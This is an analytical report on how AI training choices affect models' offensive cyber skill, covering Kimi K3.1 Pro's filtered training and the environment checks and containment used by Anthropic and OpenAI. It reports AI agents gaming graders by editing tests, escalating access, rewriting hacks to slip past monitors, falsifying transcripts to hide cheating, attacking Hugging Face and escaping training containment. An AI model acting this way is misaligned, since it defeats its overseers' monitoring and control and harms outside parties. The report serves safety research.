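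The best evidence for this explanation comes from Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026. Z.ai kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to post-training, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai deliberately added data and environments that rewarded the model for finding security flaws. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench.

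A doubling from 24.4% would be a gain of at least 24 points. K3, also a much better coder than GLM-5.2, gained only 8 points. This suggests that security practice made a large difference, and that an open-weight model did not need a new base model to improve at exploits. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of security practice, because GLM-5.3 also improved by about 50% on Z.ai's own coding benchmark and nobody has published a version trained without the security tasks.

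Z.ai wanted a model that was good at finding flaws, and did not intend such a large improvement in exploiting them. A developer that removed only exploit-writing tasks might therefore still produce a model that is good at writing exploits if it kept the tasks that reward finding flaws. Z.ai advertised the result as "emergent" cyber capability even though the model had security training, so when other developers describe hacking skill as emergent, their models may have had such training too.

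Moonshot's list of training domains does not include the number of security tasks K3 was trained on, so a lack of such tasks remains the most plausible explanation for its weak exploit results, but an unconfirmed one. ExploitBench scores for the nine separately trained versions would show whether coding training raised exploit skill more than general training did.

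## Kimi K3.1 Pro: training with and without security tasks

In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, and published exploit scores for two versions of it, one trained with security material and one without. Developers seldom publish such comparisons. The version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks in an internal test. The version trained without it, which Moonshot released, solved 81.0%. K3 had solved 33.3%.

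This comparison is the most direct public evidence on whether developers can limit offensive skill by choosing what a model practises. It suggests that leaving out security training removes a modest part of the skill and that most of the rise since K3 comes from elsewhere. But judging by the scores, the test appears to have only 21 tasks. If so, the two versions differ by only two tasks, and the evidence for the large rise since K3 is much stronger than the evidence that leaving out security training reduces the skill.

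### What Moonshot took out

Moonshot's launch post on the Kimi site describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 that used substantially more computing for post-training, which included joint reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. According to the summary of the post's cybersecurity section in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot found that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily as post-training grew. Moonshot traced the rise to security content in the general mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning mix.

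So at least one large developer's broad training included security practice. Maier remarks that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, but rewarding a model for solving security tasks trains that skill, whatever the company's purpose. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to hack, which does not rule out that it also rewarded the model for solving security tasks.

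For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then measured the effect on the xdev-bench-hard benchmark. The tasks use recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the software's protections switched on. The agent gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to achieve full code execution. 凤凰网's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news portal, adds that the agent works in an isolated sandbox and proves success by recovering a secret string. The agent has no strict time limit and no cap on its output. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

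These generous conditions may be why K3 solved a third of these tasks but exploited none of the 41 Chrome flaws in the joint government assessment. They also limit what we can infer from the scores about real attacks. The agent starts with a hint about a flaw that somebody else has already found, so 凤凰网 goes too far in concluding that a model scoring 90.5% could get past almost any security measure if it had enough time.

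### How much of the skill was lost

The size of the loss depends on how one measures it. The table gives each score in four forms:

| | Kimi K3 | K3.1 Pro as released | K3.1 Pro with security material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 33.3% | 81.0% | 90.5% |
| Tasks failed | 66.7% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| Odds of success | 0.50 | 4.26 | 9.53 |
| Log-odds | −0.69 | 1.45 | 2.25 |

In percentage points, the removal cost 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the unfiltered version had gained over K3:

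$$\frac{90.5 - 81.0}{90.5 - 33.3} = \frac{9.5}{57.2} \approx 17\%$$

The same change looks much bigger when measured by failure rate, because the released version failed twice as often as the unfiltered one (19.0% against 9.5%).

The odds of success are the share of tasks solved divided by the share failed, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. On this scale, the removal cost more than a quarter of the rise:

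$$\frac{2.25 - 1.45}{2.25 - (-0.69)} = \frac{0.80}{2.94} \approx 27\%$$

The measures disagree because a percentage score can rise only slightly once it is near 100%. A model that solves 90% of the tasks can gain only on the remaining tenth, which are usually the hardest. Going from 50% to 60% raises the odds of solving a task from 1 to 1.5, while going from 90% to 95%, half as many points, raises them from 9 to 19. The points that Moonshot removed came from the top of the range, so a plain percentage probably understates the loss of ability.

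Counting success within three attempts narrows the gap further, since a less reliable model gets two more chances to make up for a failure. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that solves a share *s* of tasks within three attempts would succeed on each attempt with probability

$$p = 1 - (1 - s)^{1/3}$$

This gives about 13% for K3, 43% for the released version and 54% for the unfiltered one. By this measure, removing the security tasks prevented 28% of the rise. The rates are only illustrative because real tasks vary in difficulty. At these rates, an attacker would need about 2.4 attempts per success with the released version and 1.8 with the unfiltered one, which is a small inconvenience for anyone who can easily retry.

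The log-odds are probably the best of these measures for studying transfer, because they correct for the ceiling effect. The 81% matters more than any comparison for deciding whether the released model is dangerous.

### Two tasks out of 21

All of these calculations treat the scores as exact, but the test most likely had only 21 tasks. Constantin reports a fourth score from the same test, 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. After rounding, the four percentages match 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks out of 21. A test of 42 tasks could produce the same percentages only if all four models solved an even number of tasks, and a test of 63 only if all four solved a multiple of three.

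If so, K3 solved 7 tasks, the released version 17 and the unfiltered version 19. The rise from 7 to 17 is very unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.004 on Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts), but the difference between 17 and 19 could easily be (p ≈ 0.66). Comparing the two versions on the same tasks helps a little. But even if the unfiltered version solved everything the released one did plus two more, that would be weak evidence of a real difference, because two equally capable versions would split two such tasks 2–0 half the time. On a test of 42 tasks, the gap would be four tasks, and chance could still explain it.

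A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of removing the security material runs from a gain of 11 points to a loss of 30. The removal may therefore not have reduced the skill at all, or it may have eliminated more than half of the rise since K3. The interval doesn't account for variation between training runs, since a second run with the same data might have scored a task or two higher or lower.

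According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot said the comparison showed that filtering had reduced the model's offensive performance. It probably did, because a model that practises a skill less is usually worse at it. That was reason to expect the effect before seeing any scores, and the scores on two tasks add little further evidence.

The unfiltered version was also close to the test's ceiling, since it solved all but two tasks. If one of those two was faulty or practically impossible, the model's real ability could be well above what the test can measure. A test with more tasks, some of them harder, would have measured the effect of removing security tasks from training much better.

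### What differs between the versions

The comparison between the two K3.1 versions isolates the effect of the security tasks far better than the comparison with K3. Between K3 and K3.1 Pro, Moonshot used more compute in post-training, added domains, introduced a shared system for checking the quality of environments, and reworked its training software, its sandboxes and the scheduling of attempts. Any of these changes could have raised the exploit score. The 57-point rise therefore reflects everything Moonshot did after K3, and only 9.5 points of it, the gap between the two K3.1 versions, can be attributed to the security tasks.

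Even that gap may not show the effect of the security tasks alone. AsiaOne calls the unfiltered model "a similar version", so it may differ from the released one in other ways. If Moonshot removed the security tasks without replacing them, the released version was trained on fewer tasks overall, which would account for some of the gap. If Moonshot replaced them with more coding tasks, the gap would reflect the effect of swapping one kind of training for another.

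Moonshot also removed the material from both stages at once, so the result can't show which stage mattered more. Mid-training on worked examples of exploits can show a model techniques it would rarely discover alone, and reinforcement learning then makes it use them more reliably. A developer might get most of the benefit by filtering only one stage. Testing this would take two more versions of the model, each with the material removed from a single stage.

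Refusal probably doesn't explain the gap on Moonshot's own test, since the released model refused none of the tasks when AISI later tested it on simulated network attacks.

### Does coding skill explain the rest?

Moonshot attributes the skill that remained to general coding ability and long debugging work, which it says carry over to security. 凤凰网 takes this to mean that removing data can lower the risk but can't stop a model from finding flaws.

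The main argument for this reading is that the released version, which was trained without the security material, still solved 48 percentage points more than K3. Transfer is also plausible because of how the test works. An agent with the source code, a hint and unlimited time mainly needs to work out why its last attempt failed and what to try next, and debugging gives it a lot of practice at that.

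Moonshot's post contains an example of this from a very different field. K3.1 Pro had built a simulator of human walking, but the simulated person did not move its arms properly. Adjusting the reward did not help, so the model tested the simulator itself instead, and found and corrected 36 errors in the calculations for the shoulder muscles. Someone developing an exploit often has to stop refining an approach in the same way and check whether they have misunderstood the program. This is one anecdote, chosen by the company, but it shows what "long debugging work" means in practice.

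The released version could have kept its skill in at least three other ways. First, the filter may have missed many security-related tasks. Ordinary debugging tasks can double as practice at finding vulnerabilities, and Moonshot has not disclosed how it decided what counted as security-related, so the "general coding tasks" it kept may include many that teach this skill. Whether to call the result transfer from coding or leftover security training is partly a matter of labels, but the distinction affects what a stricter filter could achieve.

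The skill may also come from pretraining. K3.1 Pro uses K3's pretrained base, so both versions could draw on whatever the base had learned from security text. If general practice only brought out that knowledge, coding tasks alone would not produce the same skill in a model that lacked it.

Rewarded workarounds in ordinary tasks could have contributed as well, though Moonshot's checks on its environments may have caught some of them.

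General coding ability does not seem to have risen nearly as much as exploit skill, which is a separate problem for Moonshot's explanation. On Moonshot's internal benchmark of long coding tasks, K3 scored 55.95% and K3.1 Pro 61.2%. If these are success rates, the odds of success rose by about a quarter, while the released version's odds on the exploit test rose more than eightfold. A small gain in reliability can produce a large gain on tasks with many consecutive steps, but the coding tasks were also long and should have benefited in the same way. The benchmarks may differ in difficulty or scoring, but the mismatch is still a reason to doubt that better coding is the whole explanation.

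Moonshot first attributed the rise in exploit skill to security material, but most of the rise remained after it removed that material. Both can be true if security tasks and hard debugging partly substitute for each other. If either can teach a model to keep testing its assumptions, removing only the security tasks would have little effect, and removing only the debugging might too. The 9.5-point gap measures what security practice added to the rest of the training, which may be much less than it would teach a model without that other training.

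Moonshot is probably right that much of K3.1 Pro's offensive cyber skill came from general training, though it is uncertain how free of security content that training was. The result also suggests that K3 may have been short of post-training in general. A lack of security tasks had seemed the most plausible reason for K3's weak exploit results, but its successor did far better on Moonshot's test after the company removed such tasks from training.

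### Removing the material as a design choice

Leaving security tasks out of an open-weight model's training has an advantage over teaching the model to refuse them. Anyone who downloads the weights can train away the refusals and recover the skill, but if the model lacks the skill, they have to add it themselves.

Supplying it may not be hard, however. Fewer than 500 transcripts of hacking challenges substantially improved the small models in the CTF-Dojo experiments, and K3.1 Pro starts from a far higher level. Moonshot has not reported whether further training would bring the released version back to 90.5%, so it is unclear whether the removal created a lasting obstacle or a gap that a capable group could close in days.

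A biology experiment gives some idea of what removal can do under better conditions. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The models lacked the filtered knowledge, kept their other abilities, and resisted attempts to restore that knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training on the subject. They could still use the information when it was in the prompt.

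That result is a poor guide to K3.1 Pro for two reasons. O'Brien and colleagues filtered before pretraining, while Moonshot filtered after it. The targets also differed. Detailed knowledge of pathogens appears in a fairly distinct set of documents, and a model can't work it out from unrelated text. Exploit development is a practised skill that consists largely of reading code, guessing how a program behaves and testing the guess. Customers pay for those abilities in a coding model, so a developer can't filter them out without spoiling the product.

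K3.1 Pro was among the best coding models even though Moonshot filtered out security material. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. According to 凤凰网, Artificial Analysis measured 67% in its own run, the highest score on its list at the time. Determining how the filtering affected coding ability would also require the unfiltered version's coding scores.

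Removing the security tasks may also hurt defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check their own software, especially old code that seldom gets a security review. Finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it, so a model with less security training may be a worse auditor. The test scores only completed exploits, so it can't show whether the removal also made the model worse at spotting flaws. Ideally, a developer would remove the ability to exploit flaws and keep the ability to find them, but the two seem hard to separate, since GLM-5.3 became much better at exploits when its developer rewarded it for finding flaws.

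### AISI's tests of the released model

In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results on three new ranges with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June. AISI says that it represented the frontier among closed models at that date, though it is not the company's most capable model. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results for each range:

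| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Completed 3 of 10 attempts; average step 20 of 23 | Completed 2 of 10; average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed none; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | Completed none of 12 | Completed none of 12 |

Doing Life is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, and the agent starts inside it. In the advanced version, the agent starts outside without credentials, the machines have up-to-date patches, and user accounts have fewer privileges. Each successful Kimi run cost about $42. Neither model could break into Zero Energy, the network that has no planted route and that GPT-6 Astra solved in every completed run.

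With so few attempts, the test could have missed a fairly large difference between the two models. The ranges also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Even so, a model whose developer had deliberately reduced its hacking skill performed about as well as one of the best closed models of six months earlier. AISI had to switch off the safeguards on Mythos 5 for the test, but it ran Kimi as released.

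AISI did not test exploit development here, so its results can't be used to check Moonshot's scores. It also tested only the released version, so the results don't show how removing the security tasks affected network attacks. The effect may well have been smaller than on exploits, because a long operation depends heavily on planning and recovering from failure, which the model would still have learned from the remaining general training. K3 was also already closer to the frontier on networks than on exploits, and a filter aimed at security content would do little to reduce that strength. A developer that judges such a filter only by an exploit test could therefore overestimate how much safer the model has become.

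### Moonshot's release principle

Moonshot says it does not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as AsiaOne quotes it. The company says K3.1 Pro meets this standard because it remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that such capability should spread gradually so that defenders can use it.

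The outside evidence mostly supports Moonshot's account of where the model stands. Mythos 5 came out about four and a half months before K3.1 Pro, and the Astra models are clearly stronger than both on Zero Energy. On Moonshot's own test, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash also scored higher than the released model, though probably by only one task.

But a closed model's developer can restrict who uses it, monitor its users and block dangerous requests, so the model may have been public for months without the public having free use of its hacking skill. When an open model reaches the same level, anyone can use that skill without safeguards, which most people could not do before. Moonshot's principle compares what models can do and does not account for how much of that capability users can access.

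Moonshot also can't reverse the release if it has misjudged the model's position. AsiaOne notes that once the files have spread, the developer can do little to restrict access, monitor use or update the safeguards. Maier points out that the key comparison with closed models uses an internal benchmark that outsiders can't check. An independent test before the release would address this, but AISI published its results about a month after the weights came out.

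Governments may impose stricter limits than Moonshot's. A week before the announcement, China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. The draft was still open for public comment, and a general coding model that can write exploits does not clearly fit either category.

The principle also sets no upper limit on how capable an open model can be, provided that closed models got there first. In July, UK AISI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months. It now says that this lag has broadly held while openly available models have become more skilled, and it expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's frontier closed models during 2027. Moonshot could then publish a model that can break into Zero Energy and still be following its own rule.

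## How Anthropic and OpenAI check and contain their environments

Moonshot removed security tasks from training for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but this approach leaves in place any ordinary task that rewards an agent for getting around a restriction. Developers have to find and fix the environments that contain such tasks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the risks from Claude Mythos Preview, acknowledges that some flawed environments got past the company's checks and into training. OpenAI's published efforts focus more on containment, and it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

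Both approaches should make agents less likely to do damage. But neither company has measured publicly whether these approaches make agents worse at hacking, and there are good reasons to expect only a small effect.

### How a flawed task rewards a workaround

Suppose an agent has to fix a calendar function that gets leap years wrong. The project includes a test file, and the grader runs whatever is in that file when the agent stops. The agent can either correct the function or edit the tests to expect the wrong date. Either way, every test passes and the agent gets full reward.

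Suppose the model makes eight attempts. Two edit the tests, two try a proper repair that works if the bug is fixable, and four fail. The table compares each attempt with its group's average, using the calculation from Surge AI's training run. A positive number means training makes the behaviour more likely.

| Version of the task | Editing the tests | Proper repair | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
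| Agent can edit the tests | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Agent can edit the tests, and the bug is impossible to fix | +1.73 | – | −0.58 |
| Grader uses its own copy of the tests | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

In the first version, training reinforces cheating and good work equally. The impossible version is worse because only attempts that make the edits earn any reward. A repaired grader penalizes tampering instead of rewarding it.

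What the agent learns also depends on the obstacle to cheating. Editing an unprotected file takes no security knowledge, so the reward mostly strengthens the habit of cheating. If the designer makes the file read-only but leaves the agent enough permission to undo that, the agent has to get past an access control to cheat, which can also give it some practice in intrusion. Keeping the grader's copy of the file somewhere the agent can't reach avoids both problems.

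Anthropic distinguishes two ways such rewards can affect a finished model. The model may repeat what it practised, for example by writing programs that simply return the answers a user's tests expect. Or fairly harmless cheating may generalise into different and more dangerous behaviour, as it would if a model that had learned to edit tests went on to misuse a password.

Some habits can spread even when the grader has no flaw. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in a trait's frequency after one update as

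$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$$

Here *z* is 1 for attempts that show the trait and 0 for the others, $\bar z$ is the trait's frequency, and *w* is the factor by which the update multiplies an attempt's probability. The covariance is positive if attempts with the trait tend to gain probability, whether or not the trait helped them succeed.

Four of eight attempts at the calendar task might begin by searching the whole machine instead of the project folder. If three of these succeed, against one of the other four, because they also happen to be more careful, searching the machine spreads about as fast as test editing did in the first row of the table, even though it did not help with the repair. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their equation closely tracked the changes they measured in language models during training. They did not study hacking, but the same mechanism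 could make a habit useful to an intruder more common in a perfectly graded coding environment.

### Why varied training may favour general strategies

Developers now train models on tasks from hundreds of domains, which affects the kinds of workaround a model learns. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

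Spreading training over many environments can favor general strategies over local tricks. If a developer spends 10,000 updates on one environment, a trick that works only there can benefit from all of them. If the same updates are spread over 1,000 environments, each local trick can benefit from only ten, while a strategy that works everywhere can still benefit from all 10,000. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training was varied enough. For each tenfold drop in its starting probability, the variety had to grow by a roughly constant factor.

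Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) defines a reward-seeking model as one that reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. Such a model might notice that it could cheat on the tests but do the work properly because it expects the grader to catch it, and it would behave well for as long as it expected someone to check.

Useful habits, such as testing one's own work, also pay off almost everywhere, so variety should favour them too. Whether it favours looking for weak graders depends on how common weak graders are. Suppose the search raises the success rate by *g* in flawed environments and lowers it by *c* in sound ones, where it wastes effort. On average, it pays if the share of flawed environments, *f*, satisfies

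$$f > \frac{c}{g+c}$$

With a gain of 50 percentage points and a loss of 2, the threshold is flaws in about 4% of environments. A developer could get below that with decent quality control. But an agent that looks for a workaround only after its honest attempts have failed loses very little. If the loss is only 0.1 points, the threshold falls to 0.2%. This is a toy calculation, but it suggests that the habit of cheating when stuck will be much harder to eliminate than the habit of cheating from the start.

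The evidence on whether reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo found in July 2026, in an experiment with OpenAI, that it does. The researchers taught versions of a model from different stages of training that its grader wanted one thing and that others, such as its users, wanted another, then tracked which side each version took. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This result makes it less likely that every model trained with reinforcement learning becomes a reward-seeker, but it doesn't refute Apollo's finding, because it is one replication done during a training course and Olmo's training may have differed in ways that matter.

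### What Anthropic checks, and what gets through

Before training, Anthropic checks environments for possible reward hacks and for mismatches between the prompt's instructions and what the grader rewards. It found and fixed numerous problems this way while preparing Mythos Preview. It has not measured how many problems it misses, but it knows it missed some, because the model trained on some of the flawed environments and behaved badly in them.

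A separate review looks for environments that could encourage a model to seek power. Reviewers ask whether a task rewards goals that extend far beyond the task itself, and whether acquiring resources or influence would help the agent perform well. No environment received a high risk score. That is reassuring about power-seeking, but a routine task with one badly set permission would probably also receive a low score.

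During training, automated monitors look through the model's attempts. Anthropic tested a key part of this system on a set of realistic reward hacks, and the monitors caught about 90% of them often enough to rate them as severe issues. These were the kinds of misses:

- The model did only the part of the task that the grader would check, or sought out tasks that offered easy points.
- It stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepted it.
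- It tried to use a tool in an unsupported way, which the monitor took for inefficiency.
- It used a hack that the prompt had declared acceptable. Anthropic sometimes gives such permission deliberately, so that a model that takes a shortcut doesn't learn to break rules in general.

Of the misses, the tool misuse is the most relevant to offensive skill, because looking for software flaws involves experimenting with tools in ways their makers didn't intend. The 90% rate is for hacks that Anthropic already knew how to describe, so the rate for workarounds that nobody has thought of may be lower.

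Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite detectable hacks to make them less conspicuous. After one try, the monitors still rated all of them as severe. When the model could see the monitor's reasoning and revise over up to ten rounds, about 40% were no longer rated severe. This is one reason Anthropic has a rule against training directly on the monitors' verdicts, since a model that lost reward whenever a monitor flagged it would get similar feedback.

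The monitors found that Mythos Preview sometimes escalated its access within its environment when something blocked it. Early users inside Anthropic also saw the model work around technical obstacles in ways that went against instructions or common sense. Anthropic thinks the model mainly generalised this behaviour by accident from training data that looked harmless. But it accepts that direct reinforcement may have contributed, because similar behaviour had led to successful reward hacks.

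That is the best public evidence that flawed environments can teach an agent to get around restrictions. It is incomplete because Anthropic gives no count of the rewarded episodes and did not train a version of the model without them. It also concerns the model's conduct, and does not show how much of Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software, if any, came from these episodes.

Anthropic responded by adding environments that tempt the model to escalate its privileges, exceed the scope of its task, or destroy things to clean up or get past a problem, and that penalise it for doing so. In some of them, the transcript begins after the model has misbehaved, so it practises admitting what happened and not making it worse. The reward depends only on avoiding the bad behaviour. Also rewarding task completion could have taught the model to misbehave less visibly.

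Anthropic didn't tune these environments to its evaluations or copy the situations in which employees had seen problems, so any improvement in those situations should come from a more general change in the model. It doesn't say how much each new environment changed the model's behavior.

Anthropic warns that its training monitors may miss serious incidents if they are rare, and that misconfigured sandboxes may sometimes allow a model as capable as Mythos Preview to escape. A technical error also gave the reward code access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of training episodes, which could have encouraged the model to hide the reasoning that the monitors rely on. Anthropic says that its errors with Mythos Preview pose no significant safety risk at this level of capability, but that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

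### Two incidents during evaluations

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark for exploit development. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the grader worked, not stealing the answers.

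The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, because some of the benchmark's flaws don't allow a working exploit. They also believed that the grader would check their transcripts for cheating, though OpenAI had not set up such a check. This belief did not stop them, and many worked on ways to hide the evidence. METR found falsified passages, all small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. So a stricter grader may lead some models to conceal their cheating, and a monitor that relies on the transcript could miss it.

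The Kimi K3 escape that Semafor reported was a simpler case, in which the model fetched a cybersecurity test's answers from the internet.

Both incidents happened during evaluations, not training runs. OpenAI was testing its models when they attacked Hugging Face (see also Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An evaluation doesn't update the model, so the agents didn't become better hackers by taking part. However, a developer could teach a later model the same behaviour by training it on the transcripts.

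The incidents show what these models could already do, and did, when a task left them no honest way to succeed. They also show what models might have learned from training in the same environment. As METR understands it, agents could have obtained passing scores by cheating. If those scores had been rewards, the impossible ExploitGym tasks would have worked like the impossible version of the calendar task, in which a model can earn reward only by cheating.

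But they can't show where the behaviour came from. Training on long coding tasks may have contributed, since such tasks reward persistence and OpenAI calls one of the models, an internal one, highly persistent. Security practice, pretraining or earlier rewarded workarounds could also have contributed. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI has described some earlier incidents that did occur in training, but METR's investigation did not cover them.

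### How OpenAI closed off its training

After the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes what it changed before restarting them. Code written by a model must now run in a stronger sandbox. OpenAI also separated risky jobs from the internet so that breaking into one job or supporting service should not be enough to get out. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing permissions. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it did some of this work.

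OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had focused on frontier training runs and models used inside the company and did not cover every training run or test that involved tools. It now requires monitoring for all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors that use little compute examine the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models.

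In its August account, OpenAI also says it is improving its reward models to detect and discourage unsafe actions in more kinds of task, and is working to reduce behaviour that exploits weak graders or tools. Anthropic's penalising environments address the same problem, but OpenAI's account gives no error rates comparable to Anthropic's.

The new controls did not prevent another failure. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September, and OpenAI paused training again. Unlike the Hugging Face attack, this escape happened during training, so it shows that containment can fail there too. The escape alone does not show that the reward encouraged it.

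OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days later, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation would be modelled on the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk that industries such as aviation use. OpenAI described that level of rigour as an aspiration.

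OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that the company had moved frontier training and evaluation into offline environments by late October. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the containment, and they found weaknesses both in the barriers around the environments and in the separation between tasks. This is a sensible use of offensive skill, since it lets the company find holes before a model does during training. But if OpenAI then used the successful attacks as training examples, it would be training that skill directly.

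OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, organises the safeguards by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when employees start using a model, and protection against misuse once it reaches customers. OpenAI trains frontier models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). For research jobs, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, not counting the time it takes someone to notice a problem and give the order. In August, OpenAI's target was to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging suspicious activity. Staff then had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and were expected to pause the job if they couldn't.

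### What each measure is likely to limit

Nobody has published data on how any of these measures changes offensive skill, so the table gives the effects one would expect from how each measure works.

| Measure | Skill | Habit | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing graders and permissions | Removes accidental practice at getting past controls | Stops workarounds from paying | Narrows what the agent can change in the sandbox |
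| Penalising out-of-scope actions | Probably little effect | Main effect | None |
| Closing networks | Probably little effect | Removes the reward for looking up answers | Main effect, during training only |
| Reviewing environments | Depends on whether reviewers look for security practice | Catches some faulty rewards | Catches some excess permissions |

Repairing graders could indirectly raise offensive skill. An agent that can no longer cheat has to solve the problem, and Surge AI's run suggests that strict grading teaches persistence and careful testing, which are also useful to an intruder. Graders are still worth repairing, because a capable agent that respects restrictions is safer than one that has learned to ignore them, but the repair should not be treated as a way to make a model worse at hacking.

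There is more evidence for using rewards to change a model's habits. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI on realistic scenarios that rewarded beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including in areas outside the training, and the gains persisted when testers tried to undermine them. This makes it plausible that the effects of Anthropic's penalties for exceeding a task's scope also carry over to new situations. However, a model that learns not to escalate its privileges can still know how to do it.

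Closing the network is the most dependable way to protect outsiders while a model is learning, provided the barrier holds. It also prevents one common kind of cheating, since an offline agent can't download the answers as Kimi K3 did. But an agent can practise writing exploits just as well on an isolated machine.

Anthropic checks its environments for reward hacks, inconsistent instructions and incentives to seek power. A well-designed task with a sound grader could pass all of these checks while teaching an agent to write exploits. To limit offensive skill through review, a developer would also have to count the tasks that exercise it.

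Anthropic may already be able to make a first measurement. It added the penalising environments after employees had started using Mythos Preview, so it probably has saved versions from before and after. It could give both versions the same authorised exploit tests, along with ordinary tasks that tempt a model to exceed its permissions, to see whether exploit skill and the habit of exceeding permissions changed together. Other training between the two versions would complicate the comparison, but even a rough result would be the first published.

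## The proposal to teach agents to attack for the sake of defence

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that developers should train offensive skill on purpose, whereas repaired graders, filtered data and closed networks are all meant to limit or contain it. Terry Yue Zhuo, who also led the Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo work on small models, wrote the paper with Yangruibo Ding, Wenbo Guo and Ruijie Meng. It appeared in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

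This proposal is the best argument against limiting offensive skill in training, and later events have confirmed much of it. Attackers have adopted AI agents, and filtering left Kimi K3.1 Pro with most of its skill. But the argument mainly supports giving defenders a strong offensive model under tight control. It is a much weaker reason to include hacking practice in the general training of models that anyone can use, especially open-weight ones.

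### The argument, premise by premise

The case has five premises:

1. Scarce human labour has protected most organisations. A sophisticated exploit takes expert work, so attackers spend that effort on a few valuable targets and send everyone else generic attacks.
2. AI agents remove this protection, because they can try thousands of targets cheaply and need to succeed only occasionally.
3. Safeguards on models won't stop attackers who run open-weight models or train their own.
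4. Looking for flaws is not enough for defenders, because a list of flaws doesn't tell them how an attack will unfold.
5. Developers can build offensive agents without letting the skill escape.

The economic part is easy to write down. If a successful attack earns $V$ and each attempt costs $c$, attacking pays on average when the success rate $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{c}{V}$$

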